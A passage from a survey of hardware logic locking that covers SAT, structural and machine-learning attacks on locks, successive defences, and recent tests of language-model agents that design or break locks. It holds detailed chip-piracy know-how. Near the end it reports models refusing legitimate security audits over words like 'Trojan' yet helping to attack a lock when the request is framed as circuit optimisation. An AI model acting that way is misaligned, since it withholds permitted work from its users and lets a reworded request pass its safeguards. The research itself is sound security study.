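The formula here covers only the small locking unit, whose gates are all visible, whereas for EPIC it covered a whole chip and its unknown function. On six circuits locked with Anti-SAT or SARLock, with keys of up to 128 bits, KRATT found the key in at most 17 seconds without a working chip. The SAT attack, Double DIP and AppSAT had not succeeded on any of these circuits after two days.

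TTLock has no such key, because its repair unit always flips the output for some input. So KRATT looks in the altered circuit for groups of gates that depend only on the protected inputs, and uses a SAT solver to find input values that set their outputs to 0 or 1. It then applies these values to a working chip as the input, and to the locked netlist as both the input and the key. If the two outputs match, those values are the key. This took 70 to 163 seconds on TTLock and on a similar lock called CAC. Aksoy and colleagues also ran KRATT on all 720 circuits in the Valkyrie collection, which covers six locks, and found every key.

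Aksoy and colleagues got much weaker results for TTLock and CAC without a working chip. On the six TTLock circuits, KRATT got 294 of 544 key bits right, or 54%, which is barely better than guessing, although they describe the accuracy as high. FALL did not break any of their TTLock circuits after a commercial synthesis tool had processed them. Synthesis can evidently defeat one structural attack, even if it doesn't hide the key from another.

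KRATT cannot recover the key if the repair unit sits in hardware that the attacker can't read, as in SFLL-flex, where the designer picks the protected inputs individually. In 2021, *Robust and Attack Resilient Logic Locking with a High Application-Level Impact* still called SFLL-flex relatively secure, but noted a recent method for identifying its protected inputs. Aksoy and colleagues point out that an attacker who finds these inputs can build a new repair unit and won't need the key. *CAC 2.0* (2024) proposes applying CAC twice and disguising which inputs it protects.

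An attacker can also use the synthesis tools directly. Almeida, Aksoy and colleagues (2023), in *Resynthesis-based Attacks Against Logic Locking*, put each locked netlist through a commercial tool with 1,080 combinations of settings. About half of the results were distinct circuits that had the same function but different gates. On each of these, the researchers ran an existing attack that guesses key bits from their effect on properties such as the circuit's area. They then took a majority vote for each bit.

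This worked well on SKG-Lock, a lock with a claimed proof of security. It recovered about half of the key bits from the original netlists. From the resynthesised ones, it recovered the whole key for two of five circuits and nearly all of it for the other three, with no wrong guesses. The same method did little against Anti-SAT, CAS-Lock and SFLL, where it got between 55% and 58% of its guesses right. For circuits from a 2019 contest, which were locked with both random key gates and a version of SFLL, Almeida and colleagues also used a working chip. They found all 308 bits of the random locks, but only 139 of their 302 guesses for the SFLL bits were right, fewer than expected by chance.

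### SCONE and its extra inputs

In 2025, Han and Rajendran, who co-wrote the 2021 study of synthesis tools, helped design a lock called SCONE. It builds on SFLL by adding *m* extra inputs to a circuit's original *n*, each the XOR of some of the original ones. The encoder that computes the extra inputs is on the chip in one version and outside it in the other. The designers argued that these inputs increase the brute-force search from 2^*n* to 2^(*n*+*m*) possibilities.

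*Security Analysis for SCONE Logic Locking* (Saha, Nabeel and colleagues, July 2026) showed that they don't. Suppose there are three original inputs and two extra ones, *e*₁ = *x*₁ XOR *x*₂ and *e*₂ = *x*₂ XOR *x*₃. Five bits have 32 possible values, but *x*₁, *x*₂ and *x*₃ determine *e*₁ and *e*₂, so only eight can occur. In general there are 2^*n* valid inputs, however large *m* is.

If the encoder is on the chip, an attacker can also work out exactly what it does. The simplest way is to simulate it with one original input set to 1 at a time and see which extra inputs become 1. Saha and colleagues use any *n* linearly independent inputs and solve the resulting equations. They recovered the encoder exactly in all 40 benchmark circuits they tried, taking a little over six hours at most. On an ARM Cortex-M0 processor with 400 extra inputs, the recovery took less than four minutes. The attack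 removes the extra protection but does not find the key, so an SFLL-style lock remains.

Saha and colleagues claim less when the encoder is outside the chip. Only one in 2^*m* random inputs is valid, and in six of their 16 tests, a million samples contained too few valid ones to complete the analysis. They also labeled the valid samples using the secret encoding rule, which a real attacker wouldn't know. The tests confirm the mathematics but don't demonstrate a practical attack.

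They propose to fix this by making the encoder non-linear. Each extra input becomes the XOR of several original inputs and one AND term, such as *x*₁ AND *x*₂. They tested this on 14 circuits with attacks including the SAT attack, FALL, the sparse prime implicant attack and their own, and none succeeded. They acknowledge that this is not a complete proof.

The repair doesn't fix the original problem, because the extra inputs still depend entirely on the original ones, so there are only 2^*n* valid inputs. If the encoder is on the chip, a small change to the attack should be enough to recover it. For each pair of original inputs, the attacker simulates the encoder with both set to 1, with each set to 1 alone, and with neither set to 1, keeping all other inputs at 0. The XOR of the four results is 1 only if the encoder ANDs that pair. A circuit with 36 inputs would require 667 simulations,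 and the ARM processor, with 1,020 inputs, would require about 520,000.

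## Can a lock make the solver's own problem too hard?

The SAT attack's running time is roughly the number of queries multiplied by the time the solver spends on each one. SARLock and its successors raise the number of queries, but their wrong keys hardly ever cause errors. Other designers instead try to make the solver spend longer on each query, so wrong keys can cause as many errors as the designer likes.

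### Feedback loops

In 2017 Shamsi and others proposed locking a circuit by adding feedback loops that only the right key opens. They called such circuits "SAT-unresolvable" because the SAT attack supposedly worked only on circuits without loops. Zhou and colleagues point out that a gate in a loop produces the same clauses as any other gate. The published attack program hung on loops, but only because it first sorted the gates from inputs to outputs, which the attack doesn't require.

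Loops do cause real trouble, as a small circuit with two inputs and two key bits shows:

*w* = *x*₀ if *k*₀ = 0, or *y* if *k*₀ = 1

*z* = *w* AND *x*₁

*y* = *z* XOR *k*₁

When *k*₀ = 1, the multiplexer feeds the output *y* back into the circuit.

| key *k*₀*k*₁ | output when *x*₁ = 0 | output when *x*₁ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 00 (AND) | 0 | *x*₀ |
| 01 (NAND) | 1 | NOT *x*₀ |
| 10 | 0 | stays at 0 or 1, whichever it was |
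| 11 | 1 | flips back and forth |

Suppose the original is a NAND gate. The solver first tries *x*₀ = 1, *x*₁ = 0, and the chip outputs 1, which leaves the keys 01 and 11. These keys give the same output when *x*₁ = 0. When *x*₁ = 1, the key 11 requires *y* = NOT *y*, which no value satisfies, so the solver can't find an input there that separates the two keys. The attack stops and may return 11, which makes the output oscillate when *x*₁ = 1.

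If the original is instead an AND gate, the same query leaves the keys 00 and 10. The solver next finds *x*₀ = 0, *x*₁ = 1, because the key 10 allows an output of 1 for that input. The chip outputs 0, but the key 10 allows that too, so the answer eliminates neither key and the solver keeps finding the same input forever.

CycSAT, Zhou and colleagues' attack, adds a "no cycle" condition that only keys that open every loop can satisfy. In this circuit the condition is *k*₀ = 0, which leaves AND and NAND, and any query distinguishes them. In a larger circuit, the attacker chooses a set of wires that would open every loop if cut, then works through the gates to find which keys block every path from each wire back to itself. This condition can double in length at each multiplexer if it is written out in full, but it grows only polynomially if the attacker adds an extra variable for each wire.

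Zhou and colleagues added ten loops to each of 21 benchmark circuits. CycSAT found a correct key for 17, in at most 1.4 seconds each, while the plain SAT attack solved only two.

Roshanisefat, Kamali and Sasan (2018), in *SRCLock*, replied that CycSAT has to account for every loop, and that the number of loops can grow exponentially with the number of feedback wires. If CycSAT misses one, the solver can again get stuck or return a wrong key. *SAT-hard Cyclic Logic Obfuscation for Protecting the IP* (2020) reports a similar objection, but also describes a simple change to CycSAT that breaks two locks designed to resist it. In *InterLock* (Kamali, Azar and colleagues, 2020), two of SRCLock's three designers listed the existing cyclic locks as broken. SRCLock's argument was about how much work CycSAT's preparation takes, which is little evidence of how hard the key is to find by other means.

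### Switching networks

Full-Lock, from 2019, hides which wire goes where. The designer picks *N* wires and runs them through a network of small switch boxes. Each box takes two wires, and three key bits control whether it swaps them and whether it inverts each one. The network has 2 log₂ *N* − 2 layers of *N*/2 boxes, so 32 wires need eight layers of 16 boxes and 384 key bits. Full-Lock also replaces the gates that follow with lookup tables, small blocks that can act as any gate.

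Such a network is hard for a SAT solver. The solver has to set nearly all the key bits before it can tell where any wire leads, so it can rarely work out forced values. Many keys also put the wires in the same order, so the solver wastes time on equivalent dead ends. Full-Lock also aims for about four clauses per variable, because random formulas with three variables per clause are hardest at a ratio of about 4.26. But a locked circuit isn't a random formula, so this ratio is a loose guide at best. Full-Lock's best evidence is that the SAT attack ran for 15 days on circuits with 32 switched wires without finishing.

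*Modeling Techniques for Logic Locking* cut this to seconds for most circuits of that size. Whatever its key, the network only reorders and inverts its inputs, so the attacker can leave it out of the formula and use one variable for each possible connection, such as "output 5 comes from input 12". Exactly one of these must be true for each output. This model allows a few orders that the real network can't produce, but they do no harm. The attacker works out the real key bits at the end. The new formula is larger but far easier to solve. With 64 wires, the attack still didn't finish within the four-hour limit for most circuits.

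Kamali and colleagues, who designed Full-Lock, also found a way to break it. The attacker moves all the inverters to the end of the network, then compresses the remaining clauses. They used this method on nine circuits, each with four 16-wire networks, and solved each circuit in under ten minutes. The ordinary attack had not finished any of them after 100,000 seconds, or about 28 hours.

Their replacement, InterLock, moves some of the circuit's real gates into the switch boxes. Each gate combines a wire passing through the network with an extra input from outside it, so the network no longer just reorders wires. On the benchmark circuit C7552, the SAT attack took 5.4 seconds with a 16-wire Full-Lock network. With InterLock, it took more than 17 hours when the embedded gates were random and timed out when they were all XNOR gates. Kamali and colleagues describe InterLock's resilience as guaranteed,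 but their evidence is that attacks timed out after 28 hours.

A year later, Alrahis, Patnaik and colleagues (2021), in *UNTANGLE*, attacked InterLock without a working chip. An 8-wire network in C7552 hid only 0.55% of the connections, and circuits reuse the same patterns of gates, so they trained a neural network to predict which gates are likely to be connected. On circuits with three 16-wire networks, it recovered between 404 and 416 of 432 key bits, with no wrong connections. Each round of predictions took about half a second, not counting training. They trained the neural network on circuits with a similar overall structure, locked in the same way, which a foundry could plausibly have but another attacker might not.

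### Working out what the hard block does

The attacker can also keep the network out of the solver's formulas. *Removal of SAT-Hard Instances in Logic Obfuscation Through Inference of Functionality* (McDaniel, Zuzak and Srivastava, 2024) starts with an attacker who can reach the network's inputs and outputs directly. If the network has four wires, numbered 0 to 3 from the right, the attacker records the output for 0000, then changes one input bit at a time.

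| network input | network output | what the change reveals |
|---|---|---|
| 0000 | 1101 | (reference) |
| 0001 | 1111 | input 0 goes to output 1 |
| 0010 | 0101 | input 1 goes to output 3, inverted |
| 0100 | 1100 | input 2 goes to output 0, inverted |
| 1000 | 1001 | input 3 goes to output 2, inverted |

Five queries settle all four wires, out of 384 possible arrangements. In general, *N* + 1 queries are enough.

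A real attacker can reach only the inputs and outputs of the whole circuit. So McDaniel and colleagues use a SAT solver on the logic in front of the network to find two circuit input patterns that produce different values at exactly one of the network's inputs. After querying the chip with both patterns, they use the solver on the logic behind the network to list which of its outputs could have caused the observed change. Sometimes several remain possible, so the attacker replaces the network with multiplexers that allow only those routes and uses the ordinary SAT attack to choose among them.

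With 64 wires and 960 key bits, this approach unlocked eight of nine circuits, taking from 11 minutes to about seven and a half hours. The ordinary SAT attack unlocked none of them in 48 hours, but it unlocked eight of 11 circuits with 32 wires, the size that had once resisted for 15 days. The key lengths in these tests match the switching network alone, so the tests don't show how well the attack works against Full-Lock's lookup tables.

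McDaniel and colleagues also prove that the method extends to InterLock if the attacker can control the extra inputs. An AND gate passes one input through unchanged when the other is held at 1, and an OR gate does the same when the other is held at 0. They tested the method only on Full-Lock. It does not work on the improved lock proposed in *Modeling Techniques for Logic Locking*, where the embedded gates take both inputs from inside the network. That lock resisted the SAT attack for four hours with only 16 wires, although its designers warn that simple enumeration might break such a small network.

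### Lookup tables and reconfigurable blocks

A lookup table with *m* inputs has one key bit for each of its 2^*m* input combinations. With three inputs, it has eight key bits and can act as any of 256 functions. An embedded FPGA is a block of such tables joined by programmable wiring. The designer moves a sensitive part of the chip into the block and loads its configuration after manufacture, so the foundry sees only a blank, general-purpose fabric. According to *Not All Fabrics Are Created Equal* (2021), this method is secure in principle because the configuration is so long that SAT attacks become infeasible.

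The foundry learns much less here than it does with a few XOR key gates, but an attacker can still query the hidden part. According to *NuRedact* (Das, Azar and Kamali, 2026), the attack in *FuncTeller* (2023) builds an approximate circuit instead of looking for the configuration. It looks for inputs that make an output 1, widens each into a larger group of such inputs, and builds the circuit from these groups.

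Flexible fabric also takes up a lot of space, much of it unused. Das and colleagues trim the fabric to fit the hidden circuit, which makes it up to nine times smaller. As evidence that the trimmed fabric is more secure, they report about ten times as many SAT variables per configuration bit. But the attack on Full-Lock became faster with a larger formula, so the number of variables is a poor measure of difficulty.

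All the key-finding attacks so far look for one key that is right on every input. *Late Breaking Results* drops this requirement. The attacker divides the input space into 2^*N* parts by fixing *N* of the inputs in each possible way, runs a separate SAT attack on each part, and joins the resulting keys with a multiplexer. In the three-input SARLock example, where the correct key was 110, the key 111 is right whenever *a* = 0 and the key 000 is right whenever *a* = 1, so the two together unlock the circuit even though neither is right on every input.

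Splitting on four inputs reduces the attack on SARLock with 12 key bits from 4,095 queries to 255 in each of 16 parts. The total hardly changes, so the attacker gains only by running the parts at the same time. Against lookup tables, splitting can also reduce the total work, because fixing some inputs lets design software simplify the circuit before the solver runs. With a 156-bit lookup-table lock on C3540, the plain attack took 44 hours and the slowest of the 16 parts took just over nine minutes. On six of eight circuits, the attack would have been faster even with the parts run one after another. C2670 took about 63% of its original time, and C5315 took three times as long.

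### Borrowing hardness from a cipher

For every lock described so far in this section, the evidence of hardness is that a particular solver did not finish in time on a particular formula. A better encoding or a different way of dividing the problem can suddenly make the lock solvable. A designer could instead use a problem that specialists have long tried and failed to solve, such as finding the key of a standard cipher. Such problems haven't been proven hard either. *Hardware-Efficient Compound IC Protection with Lightweight Cryptography* calls such ciphers provably secure, but acknowledges that breaking a block cipher has not been tied to any well-known NP-hard problem. Confidence in AES, a US standard since 2001, comes from years of failed attacks.

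A lock from 2016 feeds a fixed input and the secret key into AES, and the 128 output bits control ordinary XOR and XNOR key gates. Finding the AES key should be infeasible, but the attacker doesn't need it, because AES always outputs the same 128 bits for a fixed input and key. The paper's removal attack cuts AES out of the netlist, treats those 128 wires as key inputs, and runs the SAT attack on what is left. It recovered all four test circuits, taking between 3.5 and 11.5 hours. The AES key stayed secret, so a foundry still couldn't unlock extra copies of the locked chip, but it could manufacture the original design.

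The same 2026 paper presents SOHNI, a tool that combines three defences. A small cipher produces the key for TTLock, which builds an error into the circuit for one secret input pattern. Lookup tables disguise where the cipher meets the lock. The table compares SOHNI, using either the SIMON or the ASCON cipher, with the AES lock and a 2022 lock based on the stream cipher Trivium. It gives circuit areas in square micrometres for the smallest and largest of the four test circuits.

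| Circuit | Original | SOHNI, SIMON (64-bit key) | SOHNI, ASCON (128-bit key) | AES lock | Trivium lock |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| b20_C | 9,426 | 19,431 | 62,598 | 226,357 | 1,162,941 |
| b19_C | 135,983 | 138,218 | 180,554 | 349,141 | 1,287,529 |

On b20_C, the AES lock is 11.6 times as large as the smallest SOHNI version, and the Trivium lock is 59.8 times as large. On b19_C, the ratios fall to 2.5 and 9.3. The smallest version has a much shorter key than AES, so an attacker with enough machines could find it by brute force. The SOHNI version that uses ASCON has a key as long as that of AES, and the AES lock is 3.6 times as large as that version on b20_C.

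The paper's SAT and structural attacks found no key for SOHNI or the Trivium lock in three days. Its removal attack, which was not designed for the Trivium lock, also failed on SOHNI.

SOHNI may have the same weakness as the AES lock, however. Its designers accept that a structural attack could extract the altered circuit and perhaps guess the secret pattern, but they reply that the cipher's key would still be safe. A pirate with both the circuit and the pattern can correct the error, though, and so has the whole function. In the SIMON version, the pattern is only 32 bits long. An attacker who had extracted the altered circuit could find the pattern without breaking SIMON, by comparing the circuit with a working chip on all 4.3 billion patterns. This would take about 72 minutes at a million queries a second.

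### A mask that changes at every clock tick

STREAMLOCK, also from 2026, uses a stream cipher with a 128-bit key to mask a circuit's outputs with new bits at every clock tick. The SAT attack relies on the same input always giving the same output, so it no longer applies directly. Four of STREAMLOCK's five designers then got around the mask by reading the wires just before it (Tambe, Lodge and colleagues, 2026, *Evaluating Structural and SAT Attack Resilience in Cryptographic Dynamic Logic Locking*). On three benchmark circuits, this gave the right output every time without the key.

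They then moved the masks to wires inside the circuit. An attacker who doesn't know which wires are masked faces up to 10^45 combinations, but Tambe and colleagues concede that anyone who reruns their selection procedure can easily find the wires. The attacker can then remove the masks in order and recover the circuit exactly.

Moving the masks didn't protect the key either. On C3540, which had 22 masked wires, a solver found the full 128-bit key in 1.3 seconds from eight clock ticks. The test assumed that the attacker knew the unmasked values and could therefore read 176 bits of the cipher's output. Tambe and colleagues blame the number of bits exposed at each tick. But a sound stream cipher must withstand an attacker who sees far more output than that, so the result counts against the cipher itself. The cipher is new and, despite its 128-bit key, lacks AES's record of withstanding attacks.

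Their remedy is to use at most seven different cipher bits per tick. The solver then returned wrong keys when given up to ten ticks, and reached a 60-second limit at 12 ticks on the two larger circuits. Twelve ticks supply at most 84 bits, too few to determine a 128-bit key however long the solver runs. A real attacker could record more ticks and wait longer than a minute.

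## What can an attacker learn from the locked netlist alone?

Most of the attacks so far query a working chip. A foundry making the first batch of a design doesn't have one, and it may never get one if the customer is a government agency. EPIC's inventors asserted that such a foundry can't tell the right key from a wrong one, and later schemes relied on the same claim. *Logic Locking for Secure Outsourced Chip Fabrication* (El Massad, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) showed that the claim was false.

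### Wrong keys leave clumsy circuits

Here is a version of their example with one key gate:

*y* = ((*a* NAND *b*) XOR *k*) AND (*b* OR *c*).

If *k* = 0, the circuit computes (*a* NAND *b*) AND (*b* OR *c*), which takes three gates. If *k* = 1, the left half becomes *a* AND *b*. Whenever that is 1, *b* OR *c* is also 1, so the whole circuit reduces to *a* AND *b*. The OR gate and the input *c* would have no effect. Synthesis software would have removed them before the designer added the lock, so the attacker concludes that *k* = 0 without querying anything.

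This works because EPIC and its successors add key gates after the software has optimised the netlist for the intended function. An attacker can't check every value of a long key, so El Massad and colleagues use hill climbing, as Plaza and Markov did, but with a score that doesn't require correct outputs. For each key they try, they work out the function that the locked circuit would compute and have a synthesis tool build a circuit for it from scratch. They then count the gates of each type in that circuit and in the locked netlist, and add up the squared differences. At each step, they make the one-bit change to the key that lowers this total the most.

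They tested this on the logic of eight controllers from industrial chips, locking each one 100 times. With 32-bit keys, the attack got an average of 20 to 24 bits right, depending on the circuit, compared with 16 for guessing. With 64-bit keys, it averaged 42 to 47, compared with 32 for guessing. The best runs got 29 of 32 and 59 of 64 bits right. Strong logic locking resisted the attack no better than EPIC's random placement. On one circuit built with a commercial tool, three of 100 runs got 31 of the 32 bits right.

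An attacker with a partly correct key still has to find which bits are wrong. If 17 of 64 bits are wrong, there are about 1.4 × 10^15 ways to choose which ones to flip. With five wrong bits there are only about 7.6 million, but the attacker doesn't know how many are wrong and has no correct outputs to test the candidates against.

### Locking before synthesis

El Massad and colleagues also defined when a netlist reveals nothing about the key. Let *f*ₖ be the function that the locked circuit computes with key *k*. The lock is secure if locking *f*ₖ with key *k* is equally likely to produce the netlist for every *k*. The netlist then gives the attacker no reason to prefer one key to another, however much computing power they have. EPIC fails this test in the example above because locking *a* AND *b* would not have produced that netlist.

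Their own lock, Meerkat, meets the definition by locking the function before synthesis. It represents the function as a decision diagram, a branching chart that tests one input at each node and ends in 0 or 1. For a fixed input order, each function has exactly one chart with no redundant nodes. Meerkat picks nodes at random and, for each, uses a key bit to control whether the two branches are swapped. It skips nodes where a swap would create a redundancy. Every key therefore gives a valid chart of the same shape, with no redundant nodes. Synthesis can't undo this because it starts from the locked chart, without the key.

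With a 64-bit key, the lock enlarged the biggest benchmark by 43%. Locking only the instruction decoder of a 32-bit processor enlarged the processor core by 37%. The charts are too large to be practical for multipliers and ciphers. The proof assumes that the attacker doesn't know which functions the designer is likely to want, and it doesn't cover an attacker with a working chip.

### Undoing the synthesis tool's disguise

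EPIC relied on synthesis software to merge inverters into neighbouring gates, so that an XOR key gate would not reveal its key bit. Chakraborty, Cruz and Bhunia (2018), in *SAIL*, checked how thoroughly the software does this. Of 3,720 places where they had inserted key gates, 36.5% did not change. In another 57%, the neighbouring gates changed but the key gate survived. Only 6% were properly disguised. Just 180 rules accounted for 90% of the changes. One common change moved an inverter from one side of the key gate to the other.

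A machine-learning model can learn such rules from examples, but the attacker doesn't have the original circuit to make examples from. SAIL uses the locked netlist instead. The attacker locks it a second time with known keys, runs the synthesis software, and records the gates around each new key gate before and after synthesis. The first lock accounts for only a small fraction of the gates, so it barely affects the examples. One model learns to predict whether synthesis changed the gates around a key gate, and a set of neural networks learns to reconstruct the gates as they were before synthesis.

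SAIL reconstructed 74.5% of the places perfectly. Its headline figure of 84% gives partial credit when one or two of the three gates are wrong. Both figures measure recovered structure rather than key bits, so they can't be compared with the 50% of key bits that guessing would get right. According to the survey *Logic Locking at the Frontiers of Machine Learning* (2021), SAIL then gets the key bits by using the link between gate type and key bit that the disguise was meant to hide.

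Later attacks skipped the reconstruction. SnapShot, from 2021, trains a neural network to predict a key bit from the gates around it. OMLA, from the same year, does this with a graph neural network, which suits circuits because a netlist is a graph.

### From netlist to graph

The attacker turns the netlist into a graph by making each gate a node and each wire a link. Every node starts with a list of numbers that records its gate type. In each round, the neural network combines a node's numbers with those of its neighbours, using weights learned in training. After three rounds, a node's numbers reflect the gates up to three wires away, and a final stage turns those numbers into a prediction.

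The network predicts different things in different attacks. OMLA predicts whether a key bit is 0 or 1. *GNNUnlock* (2020) predicts whether each gate belongs to the lock, so that the attacker can remove blocks like Anti-SAT's. Other attacks predict whether a wire joins two gates, which is how they break locks built from multiplexers.

### Predicting the missing wires

Multiplexer locks were supposed to resist machine learning. Suppose signal *f*₁ feeds gate *g*₁ in the original circuit, and *f*₂ feeds *g*₂. The designer puts a multiplexer in front of each gate, so that one key keeps these connections and another swaps them. The added gates are multiplexers whatever the key is, so an attacker can't infer the key from their type. Deceptive multiplexer locking, or D-MUX, also ensures that no key setting disconnects part of the circuit. This defeats attacks that fix one key bit at a time, resynthesise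 the circuit and look for changes in area or power use. Two such attacks, SWEEP and SCOPE, got about 50% of the key bits right on D-MUX and a similar lock.

In *MuxLink*, Alrahis, Patnaik and colleagues (2021) broke both locks by using the rest of the circuit. The attacker removes the multiplexers and trains a graph neural network on the wires that remain. Pairs of gates joined by a wire are positive examples, and unconnected pairs are negative ones. For each pair, the network's input is the gates within three wires of either end, with their types and their distances from the two ends. The attacker hides any wire between the pair, so the network has to predict from the surroundings whether one belongs there. Unlike SAIL, MuxLink doesn't lock anything a second time, and it needs no library of other circuits.

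The trained network then scores the possible connections at each multiplexer. It might score the wire from *f*₁ to *g*₁ at 1 and the wire from *f*₂ to *g*₁ at 0.8, a gap of 0.2. If it scores *f*₂ to *g*₂ at 0.9 and *f*₁ to *g*₂ at 0.4, the gap is 0.5, so the attacker uses the scores for the second gate to set both key bits. If both gaps are tiny, the attacker leaves the bits undecided.

MuxLink found 96.87% of the key bits on average, across 64 locked circuits with keys of 64 to 512 bits. It generally did better on larger circuits, where the lock hides a smaller share of the wires. Its most confident predictions covered about 30% of the bits and were all correct. On the smaller benchmarks locked with D-MUX, the recovered circuits still gave the wrong value for 3.4% of output bits on average, compared with the 50% a designer would aim for.

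The D-MUX paper tested whether the surroundings of a key gate reveal its key bit and found that they don't. But it checked only how many gates each signal drives, not whether the gates around that signal would normally appear together.

### Locks meant to resist learning

The obvious fix is to choose signals that could plausibly be swapped. *Similarity-Based Logic Locking Against Machine Learning Attacks* (Dutta Chowdhury, Yang and Nuzzo, 2023) presents SimLL, which puts multiplexers between gates or wires with similar functions and similar surroundings. The paper reports that this cut the accuracy of existing learned attacks to about 50%.

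Other locks are designed to remove or falsify the clues around XOR gates. UNSAIL plants identical patterns with opposite key bits, so that a model trained on them learns rules that don't hold. Truly random logic locking, or TRLL, chooses at random between replacing an inverter with an XOR gate, inserting an XOR gate alone, and inserting one followed by an inverter. An attacker then can't infer the key bit from the XOR gate. But the method depends on the circuit already having inverters. In a circuit made only of AND gates, there are none to replace, and any inverter next to a key gate must have come from the lock. A successor, TRLL+, was designed to protect circuits with few inverters. Synopsys, one of the largest makers of chip design software, built both methods into its TestMAX product.

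*INSIGHT* (Mankali, Sinanoglu and Patnaik, 2024) attacked seven locks that nobody had publicly broken, including SimLL, UNSAIL, TRLL and TRLL+. OMLA got 49.97% of the key bits right on these locks, almost exactly what guessing would give. INSIGHT got 87.30%, and 88.76% on the two locks in TestMAX.

INSIGHT also uses a graph neural network. Its designers improved it with an explainer, a program that estimates how much each gate, wire and feature contributed to a prediction. The explainer helped them find clues in the locked circuits and redesign the graph and the network to use those clues better. They also extended the attack to key gates other than XOR gates and multiplexers, and generated extra training data where examples were scarce. The test circuits included several processors and a GPS design with about 193,000 gates.

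OMLA's 49.97% showed only that OMLA couldn't find the clues in the seven locks, though it could easily be mistaken for evidence that there were none. Any lock that reduces today's attacks to guessing may likewise contain clues they miss, unless its designer has a proof like Meerkat's that covers attacks nobody has tried.

Researchers score these attacks in different ways. According to Mankali and colleagues, INSIGHT is 2.87 times as accurate as SCOPE, which would put SCOPE at about 30%, well below guessing. That is possible because they divide the number of correct bits by the length of the whole key, so an undecided bit counts as wrong. Alrahis and colleagues sometimes leave undecided bits out of the calculation. *LIPSTICK* (2024) notes that learned attacks are generally scored by how close their key is to the correct one. This doesn't directly measure how well the recovered circuit works,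 because one wrong bit can spoil half of the outputs or almost none, depending on where it is.

### A library of known designs

Meerkat's proof assumes that all the functions in the locked family are equally likely from the attacker's point of view. A large foundry can tell that some are more likely than others, since it has probably made earlier chips for the same customer and similar chips for others.

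*Knowledge Is Power* (Akib, Liu and Srivastava, 2025) gives this attacker a library of known designs. Its attack, KOLA, uses commercial synthesis tools to measure how similar the locked netlist is to each design in the library. KOLA can identify a locked design even after the designer has significantly changed the library version.

If the library contains the exact design, the attacker has the whole function and doesn't need the key, no matter which key gates the designer chose. If the locked chip is an upgrade, the attacker has the previous version but still has to work out what changed. El Massad and colleagues also point out that locking can't stop an attacker who already knows the function, and in 2017 they left open whether a lock could be provably secure against an attacker with partial knowledge.

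### Agents that build locks

Language models were first used in locking research to write code. Researchers who want to test a lock often have to write their own version of it, because from 2020 to 2025 typically fewer than a tenth of publications on locking came with public code. *LockForge* (Saha, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used language models to write versions of ten locks, including SFLL-HD and CAS-Lock. One model reads the publication, lists the lock's essential features, writes a program and tests it on benchmark circuits, revising it up to ten times. Two other models see only the program. They score it against the list and answer true-or-false questions about how it works.

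When GPT-5 wrote the programs, all ten passed the tests on benchmark circuits. Two passed with DeepSeek-V3, and none with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Without the list of features, even GPT-5's programs scored between 2 and 6 out of 10, below the pass mark of 8, often because they locked the circuit in some simpler way. LockForge checks whether a program matches its publication, but doesn't check whether the lock is secure.

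In *Can Agents Secure Hardware?* (April 2026), Ghimire, Mirfasihi and colleagues tested agents that design locks. The agents chose where to put key gates and which style of lock to use, and ordinary software turned their plans into netlists. The 72 runs covered eight benchmark circuits, three key lengths and three models (GPT-5 and two much smaller open models). Every locked circuit worked with the correct key, but the SAT attack recovered the key every time, after eight to ten queries on average.

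These locks were weak from the start. Their keys had at most 32 bits, and the agents chose from a fixed menu that included XOR gates, multiplexers and circuits with a built-in error. We can infer little from this result about whether a stronger model could invent a better lock. A review by Knechtel, Sinanoglu and Karri (2026), *LLMs for Secure Hardware Design and Related Problems*, describes another system, Hector, that also runs SAT attacks on an agent's designs and feeds the results back. The review also reports that models often refuse legitimate security audits because of words like "Trojan", but will help to attack a lock if the request describes the work as optimising a circuit.

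### Agents that attack locks

Some language models can also find weaknesses in a published lock. In *Evaluating Large Language Models for Hardware Vulnerability Discovery*, a student project at the University of Delaware, Geist asked several models to analyse SCONE, the lock with redundant extra inputs. Gemini 3.6 reconstructed the published attack almost completely. Gemini 3.1 missed it but proposed a different weakness. Claude Sonnet 5, another language model, graded the answers and rated this weakness as valid, but its rating is weaker evidence than a recovered key.

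Efe, Uludag and Karpuzcu locked three small circuits with randomly placed XOR and XNOR gates, using 8-bit and 16-bit keys, and asked language models for the key (*Verified Netlist-to-RTL Recovery with LLM Agents*, November 2026). When OpenAI's GPT-6.1-sol saw only the locked netlist, it gave the full key correctly in 39 of 60 replies. A random guess at a 16-bit key has a 1 in 65,536 chance of being right. Counting replies where it worked from a more readable version of the circuit, the model succeeded in 69 of 120. Two Claude models, Haiku 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, together succeeded in 6 of 150.

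GPT-6.1-sol might have remembered the original public circuits, but it also found the key in 27 of 80 replies on two unpublished designs and in 26 of 40 on a public design that Efe and colleagues had altered. SAIL and its successors need training specifically on locked circuits, which GPT-6.1-sol did not have. Its success barely fell when the key doubled in length, from 36 of 60 replies with 8 bits to 33 of 60 with 16. The tests don't show how it would do on real locks, which have much longer keys.

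An attacker without a working chip can't confirm such a guess. Asking the model again may not expose a mistake, because Haiku gave the same wrong key in all ten replies on one lock. But a foundry could keep a shortlist of guesses until the product went on sale, then eliminate the wrong ones with a few queries of a working chip.

Efe and colleagues also tested a lock with no key inputs. Extra circuitry holds the chip in reset until it receives the right sequence of ordinary inputs. Haiku read the sequence from the netlist in 52 of 60 replies. As with TTLock, the secret has to be in the netlist. An attacker can also check an answer by simulating the netlist to see whether the reset ends. With XOR key gates, the correct values are in the chip's memory, and the netlist contains only indirect clues to them.

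### Reading a circuit without unlocking it

The readable versions came from LOCA, Efe and colleagues' main contribution. Its goal is to understand what a circuit does, which the SAT attack does not address. LOCA divides a netlist into groups of related memory elements, each with all the logic that sets their next values. Separate agents rewrite each group as compact code that uses counters, additions and shifts instead of gates, and a formal checker rejects any rewrite that isn't equivalent to the original. More agents then combine the pieces.

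A run counts as a success if the final code is provably equivalent to the netlist and has lost more than 60% of its Boolean operators. LOCA succeeded at least once for 17 of 21 combinations of model and circuit, compared with six when a model received the whole netlist at once. Disguising the circuit without changing its function made little difference. LOCA succeeded in 35 of 39 runs on circuits with misleading names, duplicated memory elements or a different arrangement of gates.

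Key gates were a better defence. In eight runs on the six XOR-locked circuits, LOCA produced code equivalent to the locked circuit, but the code still had the key inputs, and no run recovered the original design. Of nine further runs on other locked circuits, six produced equivalent code, but in only two of those was the code compact enough for the run to count as a success.

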